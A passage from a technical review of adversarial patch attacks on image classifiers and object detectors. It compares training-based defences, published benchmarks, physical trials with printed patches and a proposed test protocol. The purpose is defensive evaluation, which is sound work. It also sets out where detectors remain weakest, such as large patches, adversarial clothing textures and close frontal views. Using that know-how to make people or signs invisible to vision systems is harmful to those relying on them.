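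Accuracy declined more gradually on traffic signs. The training rectangles covered about 5% of the image. With the 7×7 square, the shortlist and 30 steps, accuracy fell from 90.7% at the training size to 81.8% at three times that size and 58.7% at five times. The undefended network scored 75.9%, 40.7% and 22.5% at the same three sizes.

Some of this loss occurs because the patch hides part of the image, whatever its pattern. A square that covers 25% of a photograph is half as wide as the photograph and can hide most of a face. Wu and colleagues did not test plain patches of the same sizes as a control, so it is unclear how much accuracy better training could recover. The attacker also couldn't choose the patch's position or make a patch for each image. With a stronger attack, accuracy might start to decline at a smaller patch size.

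Patches smaller than those used in training should be less of a problem, because a large patch can imitate a small one by copying the image's own pixels around its edge. Consistent with this, Li and Ji's ImageNet networks, trained on patches covering about 10% of the image, did better as the test patches shrank from 5% to 1%. It therefore makes sense to train on the largest patch an attacker could plausibly use, if the model can learn from patches that large.

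### When the training patches are too large

Li and colleagues found a limit to this with PBCAT. They trained three versions of Faster R-CNN, each with larger patches than the last, and tested all of them with the same attacks. Patch size is the length of the patch's side as a share of the diagonal of the object's box. The second column gives this length in pixels for a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. The other columns give AP50 in percent under the universal patch on people and under the two adversarial textures.

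| Training patch size | Side on a 100×200 box | Universal patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 63 pixels | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 95 pixels | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.57 | 126 pixels | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Training with the middle patch size worked about as well against the universal patch as training with the smallest. The detector was easier to attack when trained with the largest patches. Its AP50 fell to 63.4, still well above the undefended detector's 37.3.

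Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse of training, with slow convergence and poor robustness. They guess that the detector may lack the capacity to learn from such strong attacks, and that the patches may destroy too much of the object for it to be recognized. The largest patch in the table is wider than the person's box and, if centred, would cover 63% of the box before PBCAT restores half of its sub-patches.

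The second cause is less convincing for PBCAT than for opaque patches, because PBCAT's training patches change each colour value by at most a quarter of the range and so leave the person partly visible. The attack may instead become too strong too early in training. Wu and colleagues' $L_\infty$ training, for example, made no progress at 16/255 until they raised the bound in stages. A developer could similarly start with small patches and enlarge them during training, which Li and colleagues did not try. Reporting clean AP for each patch size would also help test the second cause, since a detector trained with patches that hid the objects should do worse on clean images too.

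*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that defences located larger patches more accurately but were worse at protecting the detection of people from them. The benchmark measures location accuracy as intersection over union, either pooling the pixels of all images or averaging the scores of individual images. Suppose the intersection is 800 pixels out of a union of 1,000 for a large patch, and 20 out of 100 for a small one. The pooled score is 820/1,100, or 75%, while the average is 50%. A pooled score can therefore be high even when the defence misses most small patches. For SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet, the pooled score was higher than the average, which suggests that they are better at locating large patches.

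### Patterns over the whole object

An adversarial texture leaves no unpatched torso or legs for the detector to rely on. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT against the same two textures as $L_\infty$ training. AdvTexture repeats like wallpaper, so some of it faces the camera from any angle. AdvCaT looks like ordinary camouflage. They optimized each texture on rendered people in front of 376 background photographs and measured AP50 on 130 others.

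The table shows which parts of the training helped. All versions are Faster R-CNN detectors, and the scores under the universal patch are for comparison.

| Training | Universal patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint $L_\infty$ noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
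| Random half of sub-patches and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Best half of sub-patches and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Without a defence, the detector almost never found the person. PBCAT raised AP50 to 60.2 against one texture and 56.4 against the other, although neither appeared in its training. The PBCAT-trained detector scored 92.5 on the same rendered scenes without a texture, so each texture still lowered its score by more than 30 points. The paper reports 60.2 in its main comparison but 63.3 in two ablations for what appears to be the same setting. This discrepancy doesn't affect any conclusion here, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points.

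Training on square patches alone gave no useful protection against textures. Training on patches with noise beat noise alone on both textures only when Li and colleagues kept the sub-patches with the largest gradients. This selection may help because it leaves scattered fragments, which resemble a printed fabric more than a single square does. That explanation fits the results on AdvCaT, where even a random selection of fragments raised AP50 from 19.5 to 47.0, but a random selection lowered AP50 from 24.9 to 14.2 on AdvTexture.

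Robustness to textures also depended heavily on two seemingly minor settings, the number of sub-patches and the share of them kept. Under AdvTexture, AP50 was 50.8 with 16 sub-patches, 60.2 with 64, and 20.4 when each pixel was its own sub-patch. Keeping the best 30% of the 64 sub-patches gave 43.7, and keeping the best 70% gave 19.0. Under AdvCaT, scores for the same versions varied less, from 43.7 to 59.4, and the single-pixel version scored highest.

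These swings matter because the published settings are the ones that did well on these same textures. The detector never trained on AdvTexture, but Li and colleagues could see its results on that texture when they compared settings. PBCAT might score noticeably lower than 60.2 on a texture that played no part in that comparison. A test with a third texture, made after the settings were final, would measure any drop.

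The other two detectors are a partial check, because Li and colleagues mostly kept the Faster R-CNN settings for them. The figures are again AP50 in percent.

| Detector | Training | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | $L_\infty$ | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | $L_\infty$ | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT improved on $L_\infty$ training in all four cases, but FCOS remained weak against AdvCaT and DN-DETR against AdvTexture. A detector's good score on one texture is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

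### Natural-looking patches

The patches in most training methods look like abstract noise or distorted shapes. The dog patches in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues come from two attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP. Both use an image generator to search for a picture of something ordinary that fools the detector. The generator is a generative adversarial network in GNAP and a diffusion model in DM-NAP. The table compares both attacks with the abstract patch of Thys and colleagues, using AP50 for people averaged over the detectors.

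| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (Thys and colleagues) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| GNAP, dog | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP, dog | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 |

The improvements under the dog patches, which the benchmark presents as failures of the defences, were small partly because these patches did less harm. AP50 on clean images was about 92.7, so a perfect defence could gain about 59 points under the abstract patch but only 19 to 21 under the dog patches.

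PAD recovered 59% of that possible gain under the abstract patch, 50% under GNAP and 62% under DM-NAP, so the natural look of the last two made little difference to it. SAC recovered 31% under the abstract patch and almost nothing under the other two. NAPGuard recovered 69% under the abstract patch, 40% under GNAP and 13% under DM-NAP. SAC and NAPGuard learn from examples of patches, while PAD needs no examples and looks for regions that don't belong with their surroundings. Natural-looking patches therefore seem to be a problem mainly for defences that have learned what patches usually look like.

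Earlier researchers had blamed the fine detail in natural-looking patches, which resembles that of ordinary scenes. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and abstract patches. They then compared the attacks by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a neural network. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distances between the three abstract attacks were 57 to 75, and the distances from these to the two natural-looking attacks were 149 to 173. The dog patches would therefore be unlike most of the training examples for a defence trained mostly on abstract patches.

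TC-EGA, the attack behind AdvTexture, is an exception that supports this explanation. It makes abstract patterns, but those it made against YOLOv2 were 142 and 163 away from those of the other two abstract attacks. NAPGuard did poorly on them, with an AP50 of 47.5, compared with 72.9 and 68.4 on the other two. Its performance apparently depended on how far a patch was from familiar ones, rather than on whether the pattern was abstract.

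The benchmark includes neither DOA nor PBCAT, so these results don't test patch training of that kind. The one relevant result for PBCAT is its AP50 of 86.3 under natural-looking patches that Li and colleagues made for an undefended Faster R-CNN. An attacker with access to the PBCAT-trained detector could search for a more harmful natural-looking patch.

### More varied training patches

If unfamiliar patches are the problem, a more varied training set should help. Zheng and colleagues built a dataset of 94 patches, each applied to 1,000 images. They report that retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of it raised AP50 by an average of 15.09 points.

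That average covers 21 results, from three defences against seven attacks, and includes a gain of 67 points for SAC on AdvCloak. The median gain was 8 points. The mean gain was 9.6 points for the five attacks represented in the training data and 28.7 points for AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which Zheng and colleagues left out of the training data. The defences did very badly on these two attacks before retraining, so they had more room to improve. The figures for unseen attacks are more informative, because the 60:40 split appears to divide images rather than patches, so the same patch could appear in both training and testing.

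The number of patches alone does not explain the gains. The supplement compares the new dataset with two older ones: Apricot, which has 60 patches on 1,011 images, and GAP, which has 25 patches on 9,266 images. The next table gives AP50 for detecting people under the two unseen attacks. The original NAPGuard had already been trained on GAP.

| Defence and attack | Original | Apricot | GAP | New dataset |
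|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO, AdvCloak | 18.3 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Ad-YOLO, AdvTshirt | 8.2 | 17.3 | 29.8 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard, AdvCloak | 52.2 | 43.9 | 52.2 | 73.2 |
| NAPGuard, AdvTshirt | 50.2 | 41.3 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

Apricot has more than twice as many patches as GAP but gave worse results in all four comparisons. It has only about 17 images per patch, compared with 371 in GAP and 1,000 in the new dataset. A defence may need training images that show each patch in many scenes to learn what the patches have in common. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only a likely explanation.

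The 94 patches are also less varied than they might seem. Eight attacks, each run against 11 detectors, produced 88 of them. Three of the eight are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and two are versions of AdvTexture, so the eight attacks represent only five basic designs. The large gains on AdvCloak and AdvTshirt show that even five designs can help, at least for a defence that locates patches.

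Variety from a single method does not guarantee the same benefit. Lee and colleagues developed IPG to make varied patches efficiently, but new patches still defeated their trained detector. Bayer and colleagues suspect that too little variety also explains why their YOLOv10 detectors improved mainly against patches from the round they had trained on. They made their test patches with the same procedure, settings and detectors as the training patches, so patches of a different design would have been a harder test.

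### Choosing what to vary

Placement is the first thing to vary in training, because random placement takes no more computation than a fixed position, and leaving it out nearly eliminated the protection on traffic signs. For detectors, the random positions should include some partly outside the object's box, since an attacker may not be able to centre the patch exactly.

Training patches should range in size up to the largest patch expected in use. DOA's results suggest that robustness often holds for patches up to about one and a half times the training size, but that margin may not hold for a different model. If large patches make training unstable, increasing the size gradually and checking AP or accuracy at each stage is better than starting with the largest. Mixing sizes also helps prevent a detector from using the patch's size as a clue to the object's box.

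The most practical way to vary the patches' content is to mix their starting points. Some patches can start from random colours and others from photographs, as in Metzen and colleagues' stored collection, where starting from photographs made a large difference. A few patches from an image generator would cover natural-looking patches. The training program should keep optimizing all of them against the current model.

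The exact shape of the training patches seems to matter least. Training on rectangles gave good protection against glasses frames and groups of stickers, so a developer can test the model on other shapes and add them to the training only if it fails. But training on square patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial textures on clothing. If people might wear such clothing, the training needs either the textures themselves or both faint noise over the whole image and scattered sub-patches chosen by their gradients.

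An attacker may also use several patches at once. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, increasing the number of T-SEA patches from one to three lowered AP50 from 32.2 to 27.1 for an undefended YOLOv3, and from 71.1 to 63.8 with Ad-YOLO finding the patches. These drops are moderate, so occasional training images with two or three patches per object are probably enough.

Developers should keep at least one kind of patch out of both the training and the choice of settings. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a study of classifiers that tell patched images from clean ones, uses a simple version of this protocol. It trains a classifier on clean images and images with one particular patch, then tests it on images with different patches. The study also combines patches with ordinary image noise, which a camera adds in poor light. For a patch-trained model, the reserved kind should differ in design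 as well as in pattern, for example a texture when all the training patches were squares. Once a developer changes the training in response to results on the reserved patches, those patches no longer count as unseen, and the next version needs a new set.

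## Printed patches and physical tests

Most of the results so far come from patches pasted digitally into images. A real attacker has to print the patch and depends on how a camera they don't control records it.

### What printing and filming change

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can, so the brightest parts of a pattern come out duller. Attackers allow for this with a printability term in the loss, but other changes in the patch's appearance depend on the scene.

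A printed patch loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. If an attacker optimizes a patch of 300×300 pixels and the printed copy covers only 30×30 pixels in the camera image, each camera pixel averages about 100 pixels of the pattern, and any finer detail disappears. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. Folds in cloth hide some parts of the pattern and distort others.

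Lighting changes the contrast. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, approximate the effect with

$$P'=\alpha P+\beta$$

where $P$ is a colour value in the digital patch and $P'$ is the value the camera would record. They estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the sign itself. If its 20th-percentile pixel value is 0.15 and its 80th-percentile value is 0.55, then $\beta$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.40. A black patch pixel becomes 0.15 and a white one 0.55, so the pattern keeps only 40% of its contrast. A digital test that pastes the patch at full contrast would make it look much stronger than it is on that sign.

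### The argument that digital tests are enough

Wu and colleagues tested their classifiers only on simulated glasses and stickers, leaving out the effects of printing and viewpoint. They describe a simulated attack as somewhat stronger than a real one. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient for PBCAT because printing errors and lighting usually weaken attacks, so a detector that resists the digital attack should do even better against the printed one.

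The argument can be written as an inequality. For a given scene, let $D$ be the set of patched images that the digital attack can produce, and $R$ the set that a real attacker can produce in front of the camera. If $D$ contains everything in $R$, then

$$\max_{x\in R} L(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in D} L(x)$$

and a model that keeps the loss low on all of $D$ is also safe on $R$.

In practice, $D$ is usually too small. A typical digital test puts one square patch of a fixed relative size on each person. A real attacker can use a larger patch, bend it, add another or wear a patterned coat, and none of the resulting images is in $D$. These omissions can matter a lot, since PBCAT's digital scores are much lower under adversarial textures than under the square patch. The digital attack also has to come close to the maximum on $D$, and weak attacks fall well short of it.

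The evidence that printed patches do less harm than digital ones consists mostly of average success rates, but an attacker can choose where to stand. For example, a patch that hides its wearer in 60% of digital images and 30% of photographs might still hide them in 80% of the photographs taken from three metres away.

### Photographs of printed patches

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published the largest early collection of photographed patches in *APRICOT*. They made 60 patches to attack three detectors. Each patch was meant to cause a false detection of one of ten kinds of object, such as an apple or a person. They printed the patches about 25 cm wide, and 20 volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of them in public places. About a quarter of the photographs show a patch on bent card.

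The table shows the percentage of patches that made the detector they were designed for report an object at the patch. "Chosen object" counts only patches that made it report the object the attacker wanted.

| Detector | Chosen object, digital | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
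| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

The printed patches worked much less often than the digital ones on all three detectors, but they were also much smaller in the image. They usually covered about 2% of the picture, while the digital patches covered 5% to 25%.

With patches that covered less than 10% of the image, Faster R-CNN detected the chosen object in 7% of 100 digital images and 15% of 333 photographs. It also detected the chosen object in all eleven photographs with larger patches. Patch size therefore explains much of the overall drop from 50% in digital images to 17% in photographs, and printing may explain little of it. Among the small patches, the share that produced any object still fell from 80% in digital images to 41% in photographs, although the photographed patches were probably smaller even within this group.

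Braunegg and colleagues conclude that an attacker who develops a patch digitally can have some confidence that it will work in print, but digital results predict printed ones only roughly. Patches produced their chosen object more often on RetinaNet than on SSD in the digital test, but slightly less often in the photographs. Patches made for SSD produced their chosen object on Faster R-CNN more often when printed (14%) than when pasted in digitally (8%).

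None of the attacked detectors had been trained on patches, but Braunegg and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN to detect patches along with ordinary objects, much as Ad-YOLO later did. They trained it only on digitally pasted patches, and its AP50 for patches was 94.3% on 873 photographs of 54 printed patches. Training on squares of random noise instead gave 93.6%, so the detector may have relied mostly on shape, bright colours and texture.

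This is good evidence that a detector can learn a patch class from digital images and then recognize printed patches. But the printed patches came from the same attack method as most of the training patches, and nobody had designed them to avoid this detector. The experiment also didn't measure whether the detector still found people wearing patches. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added pixel-level outlines of the patches to the photographs, making the photographs more useful for testing defences that cover a patch.

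### Realistic patches on traffic signs

REAP is a compromise between pasting and printing. It contains 14,651 real traffic signs in street photographs, and for each one Hingun and colleagues worked out how a flat sticker would look at that sign's angle and in its light. To check the method, they photographed 11 signs with and without a real patch in four scenes with different light, giving 44 pairs of pictures. The colours of the rendered patches had a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can't reproduce a shadow across half a sign, because it applies the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the whole patch.

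REAP also includes detectors trained against patch attacks. Hingun and colleagues trained three architectures with five-step PGD patches at random locations, starting each attack from the patch saved in the previous epoch. They then made one white-box patch for each of 11 sign shapes and sizes. For comparison, they ran the same kind of attack on a simple synthetic test that pastes a drawing of a sign onto a random background without matching the lighting.

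The table gives the attack success rate in percent, counting both missed and mislabeled signs as successes. The small patch is 10×10 inches (25×25 cm). The large attack uses two patches of 10×20 inches.

| Detector | Training | Small, synthetic | Small, REAP | Large, synthetic | Large, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | patch | 43.9 | 5.1 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
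| YOLOF | ordinary | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| YOLOF | patch | 73.4 | 12.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO | ordinary | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| DINO | patch | 22.6 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

The synthetic test overstated the danger in every row, which supports Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Lighting was the main reason. Removing the lighting adjustment lowered mAP under attack by a further 17 points for YOLOF and 15 for Faster R-CNN, and removing the viewing-angle adjustment had a smaller effect.

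The synthetic results were a poor guide to how vulnerable the detectors were, though. With the small patch, the patch-trained YOLOF looked as vulnerable as an ordinary Faster R-CNN in the synthetic test, but on REAP the attack succeeded about a third as often. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the synthetic and REAP success rates for individual types of sign. A simple digital test can show that patch training helped, as it did here for all three detectors, but not which signs are still at risk.

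Hingun and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may be enough to stop patch attacks in the real world. The results for the small patch fit that view, but the attack with two large patches still succeeded on more than half of the signs against two of the three patch-trained detectors. The two patches cover about 37% of a standard stop sign, so part of the failure probably comes from hiding the sign. They argue that patches this large would attract attention, but a car may reach the sign before anyone removes them.

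In a version of the benchmark with 100 sign classes, the patch-trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs that had no patch but only 1.8% of those with the small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to some patches. If all its training patches were on signs, it may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, as Chiang and colleagues' YOLOv3 apparently did with people. Tests with ordinary stickers on signs, and with patches on walls and lamp posts, would help check this.

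The attack on all these detectors was also fairly limited, because one patch had to work on every sign of a class. When Hingun and colleagues optimized a small patch for each sign, the success rate on the patch-trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. They call their conclusion about robustness tentative and ask for further research.

### Physical trials of trained defences

The physical trials of Ad-YOLO and PBCAT are much smaller. Ji and colleagues printed patches from the 40 held out of Ad-YOLO's training, and people wore them on their chests in two scenes. The paper gives no detection rate, but it shows four pairs of pictures in which YOLOv2 misses the wearer and Ad-YOLO detects both the wearer and the patch.

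Four successes are weak evidence even if nobody selected the pictures. A detector that finds such people only 40% of the time would still succeed all four times in about one test out of 40. Ji and colleagues had also made the printed patches to attack YOLOv2 and its retrained versions, so their test doesn't show how well Ad-YOLO would handle a printed patch designed to attack it.

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, some filmed indoors and some outdoors. The researchers who developed AdvTexture and AdvCaT supplied the videos. An ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the people, while the PBCAT-trained one found them in "most frames". Li and colleagues don't report the share of frames or say which detector the clothing was designed to fool. Since the videos came from earlier work, that detector was probably not the PBCAT-trained one.

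The videos show that some of PBCAT's protection carries over to real cloth, with its folds and changing light. But "most frames" could mean 55% or 95%, so the videos don't establish whether PBCAT does better against real clothing than in the digital tests, as it should if the argument for digital testing is right.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports a larger trial. Zheng and colleagues selected 30 patches and used an iPhone 16 Pro to capture 540 frames at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five light levels and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. That averages 18 frames per patch, enough for only one or two angles at each of the 15 combinations of distance and light level.

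The attacks grew weaker with distance, and AP rose from 60% to 85% over the range tested. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. An average over all angles would therefore overstate how well a defence works against someone walking straight towards the camera.

Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. It makes the person easier to see as well as the patch, which may explain the apparent conflict with REAP, where realistic lighting weakened patches by reducing their contrast. Photographs of the same people in the same light without patches would separate the light's effect on the person's visibility from its effect on the patch.

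The trial also showed that a good digital result doesn't guarantee a good physical one, because a defence can work worse on real photographs even when the attack is weaker. PAD, which finds and covers patches, was among the best defences in the digital tests, but many others overtook it in the physical trial. It still found the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and covered them too.

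Patch-trained detectors don't cover any part of the image, so they can't fail in quite this way. They could still have trouble with blur or poor light that was rare in their training images. Zheng and colleagues included Ad-YOLO as a patch finder but don't report its detection rate in the physical trial, and they didn't test DOA or PBCAT. They leave attacks printed on clothes and cars to future work. A current test should therefore include patterned clothing as well as flat patches, and frontal views at close range.

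### Moving cameras

On a robot, the camera's movement adds blur. Suppose a drone flies sideways past a person at 5 metres per second with an exposure time of a hundredth of a second. It moves 5 cm during each exposure, so details of the patch smaller than about 5 cm blur together. This blur may disappear when the drone hovers, and an attacker could wait for that.

The patch's size in the image also changes as the robot moves. When the robot goes from 9 metres away to 3 metres, the patch's width in the image triples, so it covers nine times as many pixels. The flight-simulator test of Ad_YOLO+ included such changes, which makes it more relevant to a following robot than tests on still photographs, but a simulator doesn't show how a real print looks through a vibrating camera.

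Robots also make decisions over many frames. If a detector misses a person in 30 of 100 frames, scattered misses may do little harm because the robot can track the person through the gaps. Thirty misses in a row, at ten frames per second, would leave the person undetected for three seconds. A test on a robot should therefore report the longest run of missed frames as well as the detection rate.

### A practical trial

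A developer can run a useful trial with a camera, a tripod and a colour printer. The following plan is for a person detector, and its numbers are suggestions.

1. Print ten patches. Five should have a design that played no part in the training, and five should be new white-box patches optimized against the finished detector, with random changes of size, angle and light. If clothing is a likely threat, some should be printed on cloth.
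2. Mark positions at 3, 6 and 9 metres. At each one, turn the wearer 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees from the camera, and repeat this in three kinds of light, such as indoor light, direct sun and dusk. This makes 36 conditions.
3. In each condition, take three photographs without moving the camera: one of the person alone, one with a plain card or plain cloth of the same size, and one with the patch.
4. Use a different person and background for each patch.
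5. Photograph each patch without a person too, for instance on a wall or a coat stand, and count the people that the detector reports.

The first three steps give 360 matched sets and 1,080 photographs. At 30 seconds per photograph, this takes about nine hours.

The plain card separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the person. Suppose the detector finds the person in 342 of 360 photographs without a card (95%), 331 of 360 with the plain card (92%) and 270 of 360 with the patch (75%). Covering part of the person then lowers the detection rate by 3 percentage points, and the pattern lowers it by another 17. The developer should also run an undefended detector on the same photographs. If it finds the person in every photograph with the patch, the patches are probably too weak or badly printed, and the trial provides little evidence about the defence.

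The detection rate needs an interval. With 360 independent photographs, a miss rate of 25% would have a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either way. But photographs of the same patch and person tend to succeed or fail together. With $n$ photographs in groups of $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same group, the equivalent number of independent photographs is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

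With ten patches, 36 photographs of each and a correlation of only 0.1 between photographs of the same patch, the 360 photographs give about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 9.5 points either way. Doubling the number of photographs of each patch would narrow it only to 9.0, while doubling the number of patches would narrow it to 6.7. Video frames are even more alike, so a clip of 300 frames may give little more information than a single photograph. A developer who films should count clips rather than frames and compute the interval by resampling whole patches, each with all its photographs.

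A test report should list the results by distance, angle and light, because the attacker can choose among these conditions. It should also give the result for the most harmful patch. To avoid picking a patch that did well by luck, the developer can select the patch using half of the conditions and measure its effect on the other half.

The developer can also use the photographs of people alone to check digital testing directly, by pasting in the same ten patches at the place and size of the printed ones and running the detector again. If the pasted patches hide people at least as often as the printed ones in every group of conditions, the developer can rely more on digital tests with similar patches for later versions of the detector. If the printed patches hide people more often in some conditions, the developer should add those conditions to the digital test and to the training.
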